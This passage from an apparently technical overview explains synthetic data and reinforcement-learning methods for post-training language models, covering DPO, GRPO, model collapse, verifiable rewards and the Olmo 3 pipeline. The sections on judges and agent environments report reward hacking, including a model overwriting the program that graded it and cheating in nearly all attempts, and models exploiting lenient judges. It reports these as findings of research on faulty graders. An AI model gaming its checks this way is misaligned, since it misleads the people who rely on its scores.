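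The first test of the idea used something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9. It was then trained on answers with only two or three headings, using either SFT or DPO.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
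| DPO, preferring one answer with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to copy answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it used, as expected. Training it on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the number far beyond anything in the data, until the model made nearly every word a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without indicating a limit.

General quality is harder to improve than the number of headings. Geng and colleagues next trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. The 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is tiny, but the two controls make it unlikely that preference training would have produced it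 regardless of which answers were preferred.

The most practical test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama variant that had not yet been through preference tuning. Its developers had built their preference data from large models' answers and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They labeled the larger model's answer as the better one without grading either. GPT-4o later agreed with these labels 80.5 percent of the time.

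The student averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks before training, and the better of its two teachers scored 57.5. After DPO on the weak pairs, the student reached 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Pairs from two models that were both clearly worse than the student, averaging 45.8 and 34.3, still raised it to 59.3.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose one direction in the space of weights leads to perfect answers, and each teacher's weights point partly in this direction and partly elsewhere. Subtracting the worse teacher's weights from the better one's gives a step that points partly in the right direction, even if neither teacher points there strongly. Much of the rest of the step is error, but in a space with many dimensions it rarely lines up with the student's own errors. A short step therefore tends to help, while a long one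 adds too much of the teachers' errors. The proof covers a simple classifier, so the explanation needs to be tested on language models.

*Olmo 3* applies the idea to reasoning traces. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the better answer and Qwen3 0.6B the worse one. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further SFT on the better answers lowered this average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team filtered the better answers but did not filter the worse ones, since a mistake in a rejected answer may make the contrast more useful.

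Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests, so its answers were fairly strong by the student's standards. The Olmo result shows that training on the contrast between two answers can help when imitation no longer does. Geng and colleagues provide the evidence that two mediocre answers are enough.

### The best teacher for a given student

Geng and colleagues tested how much the teacher's strength matters, using seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as teachers and Tülu-3-8B-SFT as the student. SFT improved the student only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and stronger teachers helped more. With DPO, the gains mostly levelled off once the better answer in each pair came from a model about as good as the student. DPO on the best pairs whose better answers came from the 3-billion-parameter model helped more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model, though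 the student had already been through SFT and may have had little left to gain from it.

Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. During this training, the student became less likely to produce either the better or the worse answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than anything the student writes, making the worse one less likely teaches the student to avoid good behaviour. Otherwise, larger differences in quality between the paired answers helped, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, with no further gain beyond that.

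The Olmo result fits the finding on SFT less neatly, because a much stronger teacher made the student worse. The Olmo team suggests that Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than the examples the student had already learned from, many of them written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If so, a model's test scores are a poor guide to the value of its text as training data, which also depends on what the student has already seen.

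Writing prompts is a separate skill from answering them. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* argues that small models can be better than large ones at turning existing instructions into new ones. A developer may therefore want to use different models for writing the prompts, the better answers and the worse answers.

The choice of teacher also depends on whose outputs a developer may use. Alpaca's makers limited it to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. Such terms are one reason to prefer open teachers. The Olmo team also filtered out data with non-commercial or unclear licences. Reasoning traces are scarcer, because a student can learn only from models whose full traces are public, and in 2025 the Olmo team found few of those. Many datasets therefore rely on the same teachers, and DeepSeek-R1,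 QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 models appear repeatedly in the sources for Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air.

### Model collapse

If models keep learning from the output of other models, their errors could build up. Model collapse is a gradual loss of quality and variety, starting with rare cases, that happens when each generation of models trains on text from the one before.

Suppose that three examples in a large dataset mention a rare disease. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes a new dataset of the same size, in which the expected number of mentions is again three. By chance, however, the new dataset has no mention at all with probability

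e⁻³ = 0.05

A model trained on that dataset cannot learn about the disease from it, and neither can its successors. If every generation repeats the procedure, the chance that the disease has disappeared from the data is about 39 percent after five generations and 60 percent after ten. This calculation does not assume that the models make mistakes. Real models also tend to favour common phrasings, which should speed up the loss.

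Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when each generation of a model is trained on the previous generation's output. They fine-tuned a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned a fresh copy on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. Later generations predicted real text less well and began to produce strange text. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church building had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation's data included 10 percent of the original text, the decline was minor.

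The experiment discards most or all of the real data at every step, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new synthetic dataset to everything collected before. They worked out the result exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the new error in round i is only about 1/i² as large, because the earlier data dilute it. The total can never exceed

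1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first round's error. In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, replacing the data made the models worse, while accumulating it did not.

In the disease example, keeping the original dataset preserves the three real mentions, though they become a smaller share of the total. The reply therefore holds only if someone has kept the real data and can tell it apart from synthetic text. That is easy for a company with its own archive and harder for someone who collects web pages today.

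Neither experiment closely matches how developers make variants. Most variants start from a base model already trained on trillions of tokens of largely human text, and they go through a few rounds of synthetic data rather than dozens. Developers also select which outputs to train on, for example by using a program to run code against tests or compare an answer with a known solution. These checks add information that the teacher's text doesn't contain, so a student can learn from examples with fewer errors than the teacher's average output.

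Selection can also speed up the loss of rare cases. If the teacher solves a problem 5 percent of the time, there is a 44 percent chance that all 16 attempts fail and the problem drops out of the dataset. A developer can detect this by counting the problems left without an answer. For stories, advice and conversation, the developer has no similar count and may not notice that the answers have become more alike if each one still reads well.

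## Synthetic training, in which machines set tasks and grade answers

After SFT, Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air in seven stages of reinforcement learning. Programs compared answers with known solutions and ran code against tests, and other models judged the answers that programs could not check. This is synthetic training, in which models or programs supply the tasks, the grades or the practice environments.

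Synthetic training differs from synthetic data in that a machine sets exercises for the model or grades its answers, rather than writing examples for it. The two often occur together, so some cases are hard to classify.

Suppose a teacher model writes solutions, a program discards those that fail its tests, and a student model learns to copy the rest. This is synthetic data, because the program graded the teacher's work, not the student's. If the model being trained writes the solutions, learns from those that pass, and then writes new ones, it is synthetic training, even though each update is ordinary SFT.

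DPO can be either synthetic training or training on synthetic data. For one comparison in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write five answers to each prompt and GPT-4o-mini pick the best and the worst. They trained the model on its own graded answers, which is synthetic training. Geng and colleagues paired answers from two other models and assumed that the larger model's were better. Their pairs are synthetic data because nothing graded the answers of the model being trained.

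In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher model grades every token of it. A common penalty for each token is

log[π_student(token) / π_teacher(token)]

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. If both give it 0.5, the penalty is zero. Ordinary distillation only trains the student to continue the teacher's sentences, while this method also corrects the student after its own mistakes. It counts as synthetic training because the student writes the text and a machine grades it. The method fails where the teacher is wrong, and it requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely release in full.

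RLHF is a borderline case, since a program gives the grades but learned them from people's choices.

### How GRPO turns grades into updates

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO, the most common method in synthetic training, does without that network and uses the average of a group of answers instead. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, give the formula as

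advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token of the right answers more likely, including any bad steps they contain, and every token of the wrong answers less likely.

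If only one of the eight answers is right, it gets +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so a single success in eight would get +0.88, and two successes would get +0.75 each.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66 percent of groups, whereas at 50 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups are all right or all wrong. Chang and colleagues therefore dropped problems that their model always solved and, in most stages, those it never solved.

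Like PPO, GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Clipping matters for an odd result with random rewards.

### Written principles and rubrics

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace some of the human feedback in RLHF with feedback from a model. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a short list of written principles and rewrote them, and the rewritten answers became SFT data. In the second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness.

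A general principle can apply to almost any answer but leaves the judge a lot to decide, whereas a rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each prompt before training began. A smaller model then marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. For example, if criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 are met, partly met and not met respectively, the rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 0.67. The same model also rates the whole answer out of ten, because an answer can meet every criterion and still read badly. Small programs check requirements such as length. The reward is a weighted average of these scores. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on a creative writing test from 59.4 to 79.8, though a model also grades that test and may favor the same kinds of answers as the judge used in training.

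Model judges tend to be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon. In one training run with such a judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A stronger judge does not make up for a poor rubric. In a medical experiment, a strong judge graded the training, but judges without access to the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78 percent of prompts.

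Jiang and colleagues tried to grade open-ended text without a judge during training. A model extracts keywords from good reference answers and writes small programs to check style. The reward depends on how many keywords appear in the right order and how many checks pass. On five tests of instruction following and chat, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model averaged 39.8 after this training and 37.3 after training with a learned reward model. An answer can contain all the right keywords and still be false, so the method probably suits explanations with standard content better than disputed questions.

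### Rewards that a program can verify

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check and grade answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games as domains for it. The only failure of such rewards it names is a wrong solution passing the check.

Gupta and Joshi found that checkers also reject right answers. A checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, for example. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of answers that were equal to the correct one but written differently. Unit tests more often make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a program that kept trying found a patch that passed the tests but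 was known to be wrong. Even a proof checker establishes only that a proof fits the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

Random errors do less harm than one might expect. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With ρ⁺ at 0.1 and ρ⁻ at 0.2, J is 0.7, so the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which leaves J at 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30 percent of questions, so the formula does not reliably predict the outcome for every model.

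Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. When researchers made a checker wrongly accept arithmetic answers that contained the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. A rare grading mistake can dominate training once the model finds it, as also happens with an over-optimised reward model.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding outcomes alone does not ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer, or that the model relied on it, even when the checker is accurate.

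### Simulated environments for agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools over several steps, so it needs an environment to act in during training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple one. For each question, the agent can search ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence, and the same search always returns the same paragraph. The agent may search up to five times before answering, and a program compares its answer with the known answer. GRPO then compares eight complete attempts at the same question.

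Environments for commercial work are more elaborate. The ones used to train Rufus-Air on general and coding agent tasks graded it by rules and by running tests. Its score on a simulated retail service desk rose from 74.0 to 83.8 in the general stage, while the coding stage raised its SWE-bench Verified score only from 65.6 to 67.8.

An environment can grade the result of a long series of actions without anyone specifying the actions. However, an agent with access to files may also have access to its grader. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The model ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems without cheating. Restricting access can help. In an audit of other agents, tighter graders cut cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing honest success.

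### Tasks and answers from the model itself

A model can also set its own tasks. If it writes a short program and an input, a computer can run the program to get a reliable answer. A developer can reward the model for setting tasks that it solves about half the time, since these seldom give GRPO a group of identical rewards. This works only where a program can produce or check the answer, and the model may keep inventing the same kind of task.

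Where no such program exists, developers can treat the model's most common answer as correct and reward the attempts that match it. Most of the rewards can be correct even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 15 three times and seven other wrong numbers once each. The three attempts that gave 15 are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly get no reward. At the start of one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37 percent of the most common answers were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct.

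Training on a small set of problems with this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024. Longer training on large sets tends to collapse, because the model can earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another experiment, supplying correct answers to a well-chosen 20 percent of the problems was enough to avoid collapse.

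### More reliable or more able

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a variant new abilities or makes it use its base model's abilities more reliably. They usually test this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0 percent. Average success on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 percent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

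*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Its mathematics tests compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

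A base model could get some of these answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had sound reasoning throughout. They conclude that RLVR mostly makes a model find solutions that its base could already produce. A variant distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at every number of attempts, so it did gain something from the stronger teacher's traces.

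Smaller experiments in 2026 had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its single-attempt success rate by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems when allowed 64 attempts.

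In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) identified which parts of a model's answers account for most of the gain from training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which raised its success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then let the base model write, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These tokens made up 4 percent of the text and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent of it. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5 percent of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4 percent.

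### Why random rewards can raise scores

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly poor rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
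| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss | 21.4 |
| putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when rewarded by coin toss or for wrong answers. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasoned by writing Python code that it could not run. It was right 60.9 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 percent when it did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 percent, even with useless rewards.

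Clipping could explain why random rewards strengthen habits that are already strong. A limit of 20 percent per update stops a token with a probability of 0.01 from rising above 0.012, but it never restricts the rise of a token at 0.9, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. The switch to code explains only part of the gain in accuracy. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the increase from 65 to 90 percent code would have added about 8 points rather than 21.

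Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen models had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests that useless rewards shift the model towards recalling stored answers.

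Memorised test questions probably explain much of the gain on MATH-500, but not all gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used generated problems and two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early midtraining. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards. When the midtrained version had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9. Individual runs varied greatly, which fits the instability Wu and colleagues saw.

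In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent, but without it no run got above 23 percent. The training could not have taught the model any mathematics, so it must have made the model better at using what it had learned earlier.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the importance of clipping and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. The mechanism is still in dispute. Either way, a higher score after RLVR is weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything, unless the test is new and a random reward fails to produce the same gain. This affects most of the field, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

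### Evidence that training can extend ability

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further training on it cannot raise that figure but can make the answers less varied. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised the success rate on a single attempt from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable.

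When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but a method that penalises wrong answers directly can still make those answers less likely. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result. At 512 attempts, GRPO scored below the base model on both tests, while a method that learns only from wrong answers scored above it. The loss of range therefore seems to come partly from the usual training method, and not from machine grading itself.

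The base model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a thousand, it will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time. No finite number of failed samples can prove that the model lacks an ability.

Training may be more likely to give a model new abilities on tasks with several dependent steps. Zhai and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on 200 search questions, using either SFT on expert examples or GRPO, and counted the problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts.

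| Type of problem (100 of each) | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| a second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the model could solve five new problems after GRPO and could no longer solve one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of new ability. There is stronger evidence of a difference between GRPO and SFT, because nine problems were solvable only after GRPO and one only after SFT. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

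*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for such gains. Suppose a task needs five skills in a row and the base model manages each 10 percent of the time. It then completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on simpler tasks raises each skill to 90 percent, the model completes the task about 59 percent of the time. The base model already had every skill but almost never got all five right in a row. People may agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the trained model has a new ability.

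Longer training also seems to help in some areas. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that during an extended run called ProRL, the range of problems the model could solve kept widening on some hard coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from mathematics and from models with no more than 32 billion parameters, so it is little guide to what the largest companies can achieve with far longer training in richer environments.

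## How the stages are combined into a pipeline

The usual order is SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 in 2024 by applying SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Chang and colleagues call this one of the few post-training recipes that outsiders can study in detail. Many developers use fewer stages. According to *Olmo 3*, the makers of OpenThoughts3 and s1 trained their reasoning models with SFT alone, while the SmolLM team added DPO but no reinforcement learning.

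### What each stage prepares for the next

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already gives some good answers, in a form the grader can read. If a model solves half of its problems but formats only one answer in ten correctly, it earns a reward on only 5 percent of attempts, and most GRPO groups of eight provide no training signal. If SFT fixes the format first, almost every group provides one.

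Chang and colleagues treat SFT as the stage that builds a model's abilities, and reinforcement learning as refinement. Before reinforcement learning starts, they want the model to have a stable answer format, some competence in every field they will train it on, and the ability to handle long conversations. Their SFT run for Rufus-Air used 512 GPUs and went through its 9 million examples three times.

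The data for one stage can also depend on the previous stage. For its 7-billion-parameter Think model, *Olmo 3* sampled eight attempts at each problem from the model about to enter reinforcement learning, and dropped problems that the model solved more than five times. Changing the SFT data may therefore change the reinforcement learning data as well.

Some preparation happens before SFT. Midtraining on 100 billion tokens raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8 and its coding average from 19.8 to 31.9. Further training on long documents lowered the mathematics average to 54.4 but gave the model the room it needs for long reasoning traces, by raising the number of tokens it could handle at once from 8,192 to about 65,000.

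Few teams can afford to test all these choices on a large model. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model. Sirovatka and colleagues built models with 6 and 26 billion parameters, partly to check the data and training recipe, before building Trinity Large, the 400-billion-parameter open model from February 2026. This saves money, but it assumes that what works on a small model also works on a large one.

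### Olmo 3's Think, Instruct and RL-Zero branches

Olmo 3 is unusually informative about pipelines because one team made several variants from the same base model and published the data and the model from each stage.

The Think branch produces models that reason at length before they answer. Training its 32-billion-parameter model used 2.25 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Programs checked the answers to about 80 percent of those prompts by comparing mathematical answers with known solutions, running code against tests or verifying that the answer followed exact instructions. The rest were chat prompts, and Qwen3 32B judged the answers to them, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer.

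The Instruct branch produces models that answer directly. Their training used 2.15 million SFT prompts, 260,000 preference pairs and 172,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter models after each stage. IFEval and IFBench test how well a model follows exact instructions, and PopQA tests recall of facts.

| Test | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RL | Think, longer RL | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RL |
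|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

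In the Think branch, DPO improved everything in the table except instruction following. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss, but it erased all of the model's gain in factual recall and nearly half of its gain in chat.

The team then continued the same run from 750 to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 processors. At the $2 per processor-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes elsewhere, this cost about $226,000. The IFBench score rose by 20 points, though some of that gain may come from familiarity, because the training prompts used constraints from IFEval and from IFBench's own training set. The contest mathematics score was still improving when the team ran out of computing power. The AlpacaEval score fell back to its level after SFT.

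The Instruct branch starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model scored 66.2 on AIME 2025. A second round of SFT, on answers without reasoning traces, lowered the Instruct model's score to 8.2, removing or hiding most of the contest math ability that the first round had brought out. Reinforcement learning later restored much of it.

Starting from the Think model still helped. At 7 billion parameters, Instruct models that first went through the Think SFT averaged 47.8 on ten tests, compared with 44.5 for those that did not. Scores improved in mathematics, science and coding, while the AlpacaEval score hardly changed and the answers stayed short. So a model can stop reasoning at length and still keep some of what it learned from the traces.

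The RL-Zero branch skips SFT and DPO. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base and made separate models for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general chat, plus one trained on a mixture. These models are mainly research tools. Because the base model's training data are public, the team could remove reinforcement learning problems that appeared in them, which is impossible with a Qwen base. The name "Zero" is not strictly accurate, because the base's midtraining data included worked answers.

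### What happens when a developer changes one stage

To find out whether DPO was necessary, the *Olmo 3* team took one 7-billion-parameter SFT model through different routes and averaged ten tests.

| Route | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, close to the 4.4-point sum of the separate gains. At least on this average, the two stages mostly contributed different improvements. The figures come from single runs, so it is uncertain whether DPO alone is better than reinforcement learning alone. Skipping DPO did not lower the IFEval score, which was 82.8 without it and 82.3 with it.

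The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when both had up to 32 attempts, which may explain why it was the better starting point. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, it helps to begin with a model that has more of them.

A model that scores lower after one stage can still lead to a better final model. Preference data tend to favour long answers, because model judges rate them higher and larger models write them. For the Instruct branch, the Olmo team removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The resulting DPO model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics. But after reinforcement learning, it beat the model trained without this filter, and its training was steadier. The team suspects that a concise model makes better use of a fixed answer-length limit,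 which was 8,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 had used a model judge to pick better and worse answers from a varied pool of models. The Olmo team replaced the judge and the pool with stronger models, but the average score on nine tests barely changed, at 55.4 compared with 55.5 for the old data. The new models were probably all so good that the answers in a pair differed little. Adding weak models to the pool and always choosing the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

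More preference data did not always help. After about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, further training lowered scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles or left them unchanged, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. Adding more coding prompts to the preference data lowered coding scores. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

### Rufus-Air's eight stages

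Rufus-Air, Amazon's September 2026 variant of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, has a longer pipeline that ends with RLHF. After SFT, the model is trained in turn on reasoning, coding, instruction following, general agent tasks, coding agent tasks and search agent tasks before the RLHF stage.

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit each reward. Programs grade the early reasoning and coding stages, while RLHF uses a learned reward model, which is easier to exploit. Instruction following also comes early, even though a model grades it. The team reasons that the model being trained already follows instructions fairly well, so it has little room to exploit the grader, and reports no serious exploitation at that stage.

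Olmo 3 can put preference tuning in the middle of its pipeline because a single pass of DPO over fixed pairs carries less of this risk than Rufus-Air's RLHF. The two stages also have different aims, since Olmo 3's pairs are mostly meant to improve reasoning and Rufus-Air's RLHF is meant to improve open-ended answers.

Later stages can still change what the model learned from the safer rewards, even when those rewards come first, because every stage changes the same weights. On 14 tests that earlier stages had targeted, eight scores rose, five fell and one stayed the same between the end of the relevant stage and the finished model. The largest loss was 2.6 points, on a search test, and the largest gain was 10 points, on a test of following instructions over a long conversation.

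The gain from one stage can disappear completely by the end of the pipeline. The coding agent stage slightly raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, but the finished model kept none of that gain. Reasoning training raised the score on GPQA science questions from 68.2 to 73.5 but lowered the AIME 2025 score from 90.8 to 88.0.

These figures do not show that the order was the best. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations, which change or remove one part at a time. They did find that instruction training helped more after reasoning training than directly after SFT. Nobody has published a comparison of the whole pipeline with, for example, one that puts RLHF third, and each such test would require repeating most of the work.

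### Where people still come in

Unlike InstructGPT's, neither pipeline depended on newly hired labellers to rank answers. Much of the human contribution is now in the prompts. *Olmo 3* drew on real conversations between users and chatbots, and on university-level questions with answers written by subject experts. People's interests can unbalance such data. In one set of 57,819 chat samples, the role-play character Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, so the team limited every character to ten appearances.

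Human judgement also enters when a team chooses which model to keep. The Olmo researchers ran "vibe tests", in which they talked to candidate models, and almost always preferred the Instruct model that gave shorter answers, even though it scored lower after DPO. They took two DPO models into the reinforcement learning stage, one with the best average score and one that did better in conversation. Their preferences shaped the released variant but aren't recorded in any dataset, so an outsider who trained on the same public data could easily pick a different one.

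### Recombining branches

A developer with several specialists from one base model, such as one for mathematics and one for code, may want a single model with all their skills. One option is to merge their weights. Averaging two specialists whose training changed different weights keeps only half of each change. Adding both changes to the base in full avoids this, but the changes can interfere where they affect the same weights.

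*Olmo 3* provides evidence for an easier kind of merge. The team ran midtraining twice for the 32-billion-parameter model and averaged the results.

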